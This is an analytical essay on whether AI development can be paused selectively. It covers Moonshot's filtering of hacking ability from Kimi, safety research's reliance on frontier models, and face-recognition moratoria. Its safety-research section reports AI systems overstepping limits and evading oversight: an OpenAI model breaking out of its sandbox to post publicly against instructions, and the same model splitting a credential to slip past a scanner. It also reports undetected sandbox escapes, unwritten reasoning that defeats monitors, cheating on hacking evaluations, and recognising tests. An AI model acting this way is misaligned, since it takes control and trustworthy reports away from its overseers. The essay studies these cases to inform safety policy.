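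As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at attacking software, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) commentary on the release, Moonshot traced this ability to security material scattered through the general training data and to some reinforcement learning tasks about security. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Its stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

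Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so the two can be compared directly. Both versions had to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks, with three attempts at each task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Their predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

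Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over K3 and the released version still gained 48, so most of the improvement in hacking came without the security material. Some of it probably came from better programming in general, and some from security knowledge that K3 had already learned in pretraining, before Moonshot began filtering. The filter may also have missed some security material. Moonshot's filtering had a much weaker effect than the interventions in the two smaller studies, which produced near-total ignorance, but Moonshot intervened later in training and on a skill that overlaps heavily with one it wanted to keep.

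General ability clearly did not collapse. On Moonshot's test of long programming projects, the released model scored 61.2 percent and K3 scored 55.95. On a test with deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims was 8.3 percent for the released model and 23.4 percent for K3. Both comparisons are with K3, not the unfiltered version, so the filtering may still have made the model somewhat worse.

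The figures comparing the model with other companies' models come from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of the weights.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | ExploitBench (security) | ExploitGym (security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 |
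| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Claude Opus 5.5 on the programming test but well behind it on both security tests. GPT-6 Astra is weaker than Kimi on the programming test but twice as good on ExploitGym. So models with similar programming scores can differ a lot in hacking ability. Kimi's gap should not be attributed entirely to the filter, though. K3 had no such filter and was already far behind American models on security tests in the summer, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported.

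### One general ability or many separate ones

Some advocates of a narrow pause rely on this unevenness. They argue that AI has no single quality of intelligence that rises in every area at once. Models improve at whatever their developers buy data and reinforcement learning tasks for, so developers largely choose which areas advance by deciding what to pay for. On this view, a pause could cover only the research that leads towards recursive self-improvement, while companies go on building specialist systems for biology, mathematics or materials. A company that spent a frontier model's whole budget on biology might get a system that is, at a guess, 10 to 100 times more capable in that field but has little ability to build AI.

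DeepMind has already built AI systems with narrow capabilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and is useful to biologists, though it can't write a program.

The evidence on the other side comes from benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of them. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element the g factor. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests.

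Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, searched in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* for the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This mix accounted for about half of that variation. Every benchmark counted positively in it, and most had similar weights, whether they tested science, programming or mathematics. The remaining variation looked mostly like noise.

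Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order on both tests and 0 means no relation. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for those of different kinds, so a model's rank on a programming test predicted its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicted its rank on another programming test.

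Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one that found a single general factor and one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The correlations may also overstate how closely capabilities are linked, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only a few models in common.

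A strong general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs every task, so raising it improves the model at all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but companies pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, so even a strong general factor would not settle whether a pause can separate capabilities. A pause on one capability could work well in the contingent world, but in the deep world it would either fail or turn into a general pause.

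Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world, in which capabilities improve together because developers work on all of them. After the general factor, the next strongest pattern was being good at computer tasks that need many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on this pattern, so the analysis calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this skill had not made its models of that time exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI did not consider it strong evidence.

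The filtering experiments are more useful here because the researchers changed only one thing. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, their model kept its knowledge of physics, as it should in the contingent world. The Kimi results are closer to the deep world. In July, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compared K3 with Anthropic's Fable, one of the strongest models available, although K3's security scores lagged far behind. Three months of broad additional training, even without the security material, raised its hacking score from 33 to 81 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed its rivals on security tests, so its profile stayed uneven, but its hacking skill had risen along with its other abilities.

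Factual subjects seem fairly easy to separate, but skills built from general abilities, such as hacking, seem much harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set OpenAI's models to attack a simulated company network and reported that they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools. Deleting security text from the training data would not remove those abilities. Automated AI research is probably also hard to separate, since it consists largely of programming, running experiments and interpreting the results.

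### What defenders lose

If a developer filters out a model's ability to find software flaws, both attackers and the people who repair software lose it. One reason Moonshot gave for publishing its weights is that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

A company that keeps its weights private can choose who gets the restricted capability. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a model trained on filtered data and trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could restore the missing knowledge with fairly little compute, without retraining the model from scratch.

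Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model without filtering, keeping it out of general release and offering it to selected organisations for defensive work (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more sent to the software's maintainers.

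If Anthropic had trained the skill out of its models, maintainers might not know about any of these roughly 5,100 flaws. But only about 4 percent were marked as fixed, and attackers can still exploit a flaw that nobody has repaired. Repairs have been the limiting step so far, so withholding the skill would have done much less immediate harm than the number of discoveries suggests. That harm would grow as maintainers caught up on repairs.

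The downside of holding back this skill also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If every developer stopped improving it, defenders and attackers would both lose a tool. If only the careful developers stopped, attackers could use another developer's model, and defenders who relied on the careful companies would be worse off.

As an easier compromise, the Chinese company Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This gave defenders a head start without removing anything from the model.

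### One filtered model among many

The experiments show that a developer can weaken a skill in its own model if it wants to. They provide little evidence about whether a whole field would stop acquiring the skill, because that depends on developers who don't want to filter anything.

China came closest to a shared effort in the autumn of 2026. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba launched its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The government had just proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, so the companies had a reason to be careful besides their own judgement.

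Other developers kept going, so anyone who wanted an open model for an attack could choose DeepSeek's instead. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, more than the filtered Kimi, though it was far weaker on the programming test, at 42.3 against 65.7. Ding and Anderson report that hackers had already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in the summer that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

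The closed models were also improving quickly. AISI's simulated network had no planted weakness, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A real company with a good security team would be a harder target, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router made the task easier than intended. Even so, the improvement from one model to the next is large.

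Moonshot promises only not to push the frontier forward, so the level of hacking skill it accepts rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger. Maier notes that the company justified the release by pointing to closed models that had been public for at least three months. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that, even with the filter, Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important security benchmark. To hold the skill at a fixed level, every developer whose models outsiders can use would have to accept the same limit and filter each new model.

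## How far safety research depends on new models

If every developer accepted the same limit, it would also affect safety researchers, because they study the same models that companies sell. Some critics of pausing think the harm to safety research would be large enough to defeat the purpose of a pause.

### The feedback argument

Engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch it fail and revise it. In the 2023 debate, critics of a pause said that alignment works the same way, and that a halt would force researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, although the failures that worried them would come from stronger ones. Some history supported the critics' argument. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, people who worried about advanced AI had no general system to experiment on, so they worked on theory and thought experiments and occasionally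 trained small agents in toy environments. In the critics' view, very little of that work helped align the language models that came later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why alignment research might depend on frontier models. One is that results from a weak model may not carry over to a model with human-level abilities. The other is the hope that stronger models will do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align later systems, and Google DeepMind expects future AI to help people oversee AI.

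In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts this argument for the past. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He draws the opposite conclusion about 2026, calling the current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He is not a neutral judge, since he runs Anthropic and wants any slowdown to protect the developers' commercial position.

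The critics of 2023 and Amodei agree that safety researchers need good models to study, but they disagree about how much researchers can still learn from existing ones. The critics thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so a few more months with it would teach them little. If the models of 2026 still misbehave in ways that nobody can prevent, researchers have plenty to work on without a new one.

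### Failures that only newer models showed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from that year that closely fits the feedback argument. OpenAI had trained a general model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff who used it under supervision saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one case the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the model followed the contest rules, which required a public submission. Its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, should have blocked this. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI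 closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and later record-setting entries built on it.

In another case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner stopped it after detecting an access credential in the model's code. The model then split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program ran. A safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss this because each step may look acceptable.

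Researchers could hardly have seen these failures in a weaker model, which would have stopped at the first obstacle. Seeing them also took hours or days of real use. But OpenAI applied most of what it learned while the model was out of service. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. In OpenAI's own assessment, which replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face the same month, so the company had clearly not solved the problem in general.

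Newer models have also become harder to monitor. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. Several of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

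AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The test somewhat overstates the everyday danger because AISI used a version without safeguards. The model also refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name Derwent, scored 32 percent, so the rate does not rise with every model.

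Older models could already do a little reasoning without writing it down, but nobody could have used them to measure how quickly monitoring would become less effective. A monitor that worked on a model from early 2026 needs to be tested again on a model from the end of that year.

### What older models could still teach

AISI had predicted the direction of this change in May. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews, earlier studies and internal analysis to describe how oversight was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the relevant properties were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. Researchers therefore foresaw the problem without the newer models, and learned from those models how fast it was coming. If companies had paused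 in May, they would have had the warning and more time to act on it, and the models that get past monitors would not have existed yet. But the first stronger model after the pause might have surprised them.

Some bad behaviour does not depend on how capable a model is. In July, AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or attacking systems outside the exercise. Stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Both Claude models cheated less than all three OpenAI models, which fits AISI's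 explanation that training methods matter more than ability.

A researcher who wants to know why models cheat could study GPT-5.4 for a long time. The evidence is limited because all five models were fairly close in strength and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases of cheating. A stronger model might also hide its cheating better.

Companies have not read all the evidence they already hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents in July. The fourth dated from January, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share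 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Evidence of the January break-in had been in the files for seven months, and finding it required only time and an existing model.

Developers also rely on older models when they argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case against severe hidden misalignment in the company's latest models on experience with their predecessors. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. That possibility is the best reason to take the feedback argument seriously, and work on older models cannot rule it out.

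### AI systems as safety researchers

The second reason safety research depends on frontier models is that AI can do the research itself. One well-known study has measured this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

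Success on this problem has a simple score, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60 on a test and the student could reach 80 with perfect supervision. If the student reaches 70 after learning from the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap.

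Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent. Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 97 percent. In the example, those results correspond to scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents worked a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. According to The Decoder, they were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction and access to a forum for sharing results.

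This result is striking but narrow. The agents had far more working hours than the two people, and a server scored their ideas automatically, which is not possible for most alignment problems. The student had about 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion, both tiny by 2026 standards. The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests of deception, flattery and resistance to prompts that bypass safeguards. The company admits that success in alignment research is enormously hard to measure, so better scores on these tests may not mean much safer models.

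The experiment still matters for the question of pausing because the new model did the research, and the models it studied were small and old. All of this work would have been possible under a pause on stronger models. The experiment therefore gives some support to pausing once AI is good enough to help with safety work.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, objects that an AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and probably by more. Capability gains are easy to measure, and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. The figures so far support him. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted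 for most of the acceleration. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety research as a whole.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the effect of such a speed-up with a doubling, which happens to match METR's estimate. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety researchers would then have to work twice as fast to learn as much about each generation as they did before.

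### METR's review of Anthropic's models

If the alignment of existing models were largely solved, the critics of 2023 would be right that studying them further brings little. In October 2026, METR examined a related claim, Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

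The review was relatively lightweight. Its three writers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change before publication, so there is little sign that the company softened them.

A model's limited ability is reassuring only until a stronger model arrives. For automated research, that reassurance may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after an assessment with much more access, also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

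The October review is fairly strong evidence against the feedback argument. A leading developer with full access to its own models could not convince a reviewer that they were aligned. If development of stronger models stopped, researchers could still work on that question and would have more time to do so. Wen and colleagues add that their research is limited by a shortage of people, because they have far more promising directions than researchers. If AI agents relieve that shortage, researchers will run out of questions about current models sooner, and a long pause will start to hold back safety research more.

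More time with a model does not guarantee better evidence about it, though. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. In 96 percent of cases in one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it can pass any number of tests. Researchers would need to spend part of a pause making tests more realistic.

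### Evaluation without the power to stop

Much safety research assesses how dangerous a model is, and the results are most useful to someone who can act on them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes making AI safe, judging how risky it is, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use his model to explain how these fit together. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI that it can build or use safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI that it has built or used so far. Safety research raises the range and ordinary AI research raises the frontier. The danger starts when the frontier passes the range. Evaluators try to predict when this will happen, but their predictions don't prevent it if the company builds the unsafe model anyway.

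On this view, a race undermines the research meant to make it safe. Forecasts, tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals all lose much of their value when nobody can stop racing. So do methods for containing a model that may be misaligned, since they work only up to a certain level of ability.

Evaluation has some use even without restraint, since a bad result can lead a company to improve its safeguards or persuade a government to step in. Still, OpenAI's repair of its long-running model depended on being able to withdraw the model first, which was easy because few people were using it and no customer had it. Restraint by a whole company is less certain. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance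 about risk.

### Where safety research and capability research overlap

A pause that exempts safety research needs a way to identify that research. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that many of the safety scores rose with ability and with training compute. A developer could therefore announce progress on safety when it had only built a larger model. The models in that comparison are long out of date, but the same problem has come up since.

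OpenAI found that its long-running model got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. Training it to remember them better also kept it aligned for longer. Customers would pay for better memory over long tasks. The same defect may make a model forget that it must leave a certain server alone and forget which file it is editing, and one piece of training could fix both.

In Anthropic's experiment with weak supervision, the score measures how much of a strong model's ability the trainers bring out, so a method that scores well would be as useful to a company that wants better models from cheap, unreliable feedback as to someone worried about losing control of AI. Tests can also serve both safety and capability work. A hacking exercise with an automatic check can measure how dangerous a model is, and a developer could also use it as a reinforcement learning task to make the model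 better at hacking.

Other safety work is easier to separate from work that makes models more capable. Cheating rates in AISI's exercises did not rise or fall with the models' ability, so developers can make progress on cheating, or neglect it, without changing a model's general ability. Research on monitoring doesn't improve the model being monitored either, but it can speed up deployment. For example, OpenAI restored its staff's access to the long-running model once the monitor was working.

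This makes a project's purpose a poor test for exempting it. If officials exempted everything that researchers call safety work, much capability research could continue under that name. If they exempted only work that makes no model more capable, they would forbid repairs such as OpenAI's. It is easier to limit the strength of the models involved, or the compute, and allow any research below those limits.

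### Which pauses spare safety research

The cost to safety research depends mostly on what a pause takes away from researchers.

| What stops | What safety researchers keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | Existing models, both to study and to use as assistants | Early sight of failures that appear only in stronger models |
| Release to customers | Study inside the companies | Evidence from wide use, and often access for outsiders |
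| All use, including by the developer's staff | Old transcripts | The long, supervised use that exposed OpenAI's failures |
| All work on one capability area, such as hacking | Study of models in other areas | Tests and repairs in that area |
| Automated AI research | Studies that people run themselves | AI agents as safety researchers |

A stop to stronger models does the least damage, as long as its rules leave room for experiments. Researchers need to retrain current models, as OpenAI did, and to run them at length. Carlsmith thinks a pause should mainly make time for alignment research on real systems. He thinks AI will have to do much of that work because human researchers are scarce and slow. The rules would therefore have to allow enough inference compute and access to sufficiently capable models. He would rather see a check that developers can pass at each new level of capability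 than one long pause. Such checks also answer part of the feedback argument, because researchers see each new generation before anyone builds the next.

Like McAleese, Carlsmith weighs each year of delay against the other dangers people face in the meantime. On his figures, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. However, nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk.

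Stopping work in a whole area harms safety research more, and in the case of hacking the harm would be large. Anthropic's four incidents happened during security tests, and so did the cheating that AISI recorded. If a ban on work in this area covered tests as well as training, researchers would lose some of their best opportunities to see models break rules. In other areas they would lose models to experiment on, such as the vision models that many researchers use. Bans on access have a similar effect, and they affect outside researchers most, because the developer at least keeps its records.

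A pause on automated AI research is the hardest to fit around safety work. Read literally, it would have forbidden the Anthropic experiment, in which AI agents ran trials on how to train models. Officials could instead let agents train only small models. The student model in that experiment was about 700 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the size limit could be far above that and still keep agents away from frontier training. But the experiment's gains disappeared in production. Safety researchers can find out which methods work at full scale only by testing them on large models, and the limit would bar agents from doing that testing.

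## Computer vision: what happened when people tried to stop

Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, makes up roughly a third of all published AI research, according to CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*. Since 2019, one of its best-known researchers has left the field on principle, three large companies have restricted their sales of face recognition, and several cities and the European Union have banned particular uses. It is hard to be sure what would have happened without these events, since they were not experiments, but we can see who carried on afterwards and how quickly the technology improved.

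### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In 2015 Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, and his colleagues released YOLO (You Only Look Once), which did both in a single pass through one neural network. That made it fast enough for live video, and anyone could download the code. Google and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work, according to *Code No Evil*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

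In a 2018 talk, Redmon said he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help battlefield drones track targets. He released the third version, YOLOv3, in April 2018 and did not make a fourth. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research because the "military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". Synced reported in *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) that the remark came out of a discussion about NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had just told authors to describe the broader impact of their work.

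Other people released the fourth version two months later, and many more have followed.

| Version | Date | Who released it |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO to YOLOv3 | 2015 to April 2018 | Redmon and colleagues |
| YOLOv4 | April 2020 | Alexey Bochkovskiy and two researchers in Taiwan |
| YOLOv5 | June 2020 | Ultralytics, a company |
| PP-YOLO | 2020 | The PaddlePaddle team at Baidu, a Chinese technology company |
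| YOLOv7 | 2022 | The YOLOv4 team |
| YOLO26 | 2025 | Ultralytics |

YOLOv4 still ran on Darknet, software Redmon had written and published, so nobody needed his agreement to continue. Some developers disputed whether YOLOv5 deserved the name, but it was easy to use and became hugely popular (*YOLO26*, 2025). *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) covers versions up to YOLO27. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) recommends YOLOv7 for robotics, autonomous driving and surveillance, the last of which is close to what made Redmon leave.

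Two years passed between YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, so his decision may have delayed the series, but it probably did not delay object detection much. Google researchers published a rival detector, EfficientDet, during the gap. Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reported that YOLOv4 was twice as fast as EfficientDet with comparable performance. In the newsletter *Import AI 201*, Clark (2020) took the episode as an example of how hard it is to control a technology once its creator has let it go.

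Redmon has since returned to vision research at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, where he works on models that analyse satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. *Code No Evil* had suggested in 2020 that opting out might achieve less than shaping the field from within, and he seems to have done some of both.

One person leaving a field after the code is public is a very weak form of stopping, so it is poor evidence about the effects of a binding, field-wide halt. Large companies have more to withhold than an individual does.

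### IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

Face recognition comes in two forms. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single stored photo, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. A one-to-many search compares a face with a database to identify the person, and police use it to look for suspects.

By 2020 there was good evidence that commercial systems made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Clark recounts that the 2018 study *Gender Shades* found harmful biases in every system it tested. That year the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's software, Rekognition, matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots, a result that Amazon disputed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government, reported in 2019 that accuracy differed between demographic groups in most of the algorithms it studied.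 A police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and within weeks of the first protests three companies announced limits on what they would sell.

IBM's announcement sounded the most sweeping. In 2020 the company told Congress that it would no longer offer "general purpose" face recognition software and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Three years later it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office, as Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The platform was to match fingerprints first, then faces for immigration officials, and finally faces for the police. It would run one-to-many searches, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance. IBM replied that it still offered no general-purpose face recognition, and that the platform could not pick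 faces out of a crowd because it could not take in video. By then the pledge had disappeared from IBM's website, according to TechSpot.

Amazon promised less and kept to it for longer. It stopped police use of Rekognition for one year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules, and exempted groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children. Congress did not pass a law that year. In May 2021, after 40 advocacy groups had demanded a permanent ban, Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. It was still in force in 2023, when a spokeswoman described it as applying to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. That wording leaves many other uses uncovered. According to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*, the department disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, and neither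 side would tell reporters whether it involved face recognition. Amazon maintained that the project did not breach the moratorium, Computer Weekly reported. This may well be true, since Rekognition also analyses objects and scenes.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Microsoft was not selling it to them at the time, so it lost no existing police customers. It later added restrictions. In June 2022 it withdrew features that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a face, but kept them in an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). In 2024 Microsoft clarified that US police must not use its Azure OpenAI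 service, which rents out OpenAI's models, for face recognition (Biometric Update, *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). By then general models could interpret photographs, so a rule that covered only dedicated face recognition software would have left a gap.

Smith also warned in 2020 that if all the responsible companies left this market, they would leave it to sellers unwilling to take a stand. His concern was reasonable, but the three companies were never the main source of the technology. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST's March 2021 report on one-to-many searches (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), plotted the results of 14 leading algorithms. One came from Microsoft and none from IBM or Amazon. Others came from NEC of Japan, IDEMIA of France and SenseTime of China.

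Clearview AI, the American supplier that attracted the most attention, built its database by copying billions of photos from websites and social media. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave it a $9.2 million contract for investigations into child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. US border officials began piloting Clearview's software the same year, FedScoop reported, and by June 2026 a US Army special forces unit had bought licences too. Nobody has measured how many police searches the three moratoria prevented. Some departments may have given up on the technology, but those that wanted it could easily buy it from other suppliers.

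### City bans and the European Union's prohibitions

Laws can restrict the buyers of a technology as well as its sellers. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to forbid its own departments, including the police, to use face recognition. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Some bans did not last. New Orleans, for example, adopted one at the end of 2020 and relaxed it in 2022.

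Police also found ways around the bans. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had both banned police use of facial recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. It found few requests, at least five from San Francisco and at least 13 from Austin, so the bans probably did cut use a lot. But a city council has no power over the software that police use in other towns, and Austin's officers did get results from their neighbours.

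The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, cover far more people. Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not run live face recognition in public places unless they are searching for victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent attack, or looking for suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, they normally need permission first from a judge or an independent authority. Police may still run face recognition on recorded footage under looser conditions. The Act exempts military and national security systems, as well as research on products not yet on the market.

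The scraping ban covers almost exactly what Clearview does. But data protection regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands had already fined the company a total of more than 90 million euros, and Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed their authority. The EU can keep such a company out of its market much more easily than it can make the company delete a database.

### Accuracy went on improving

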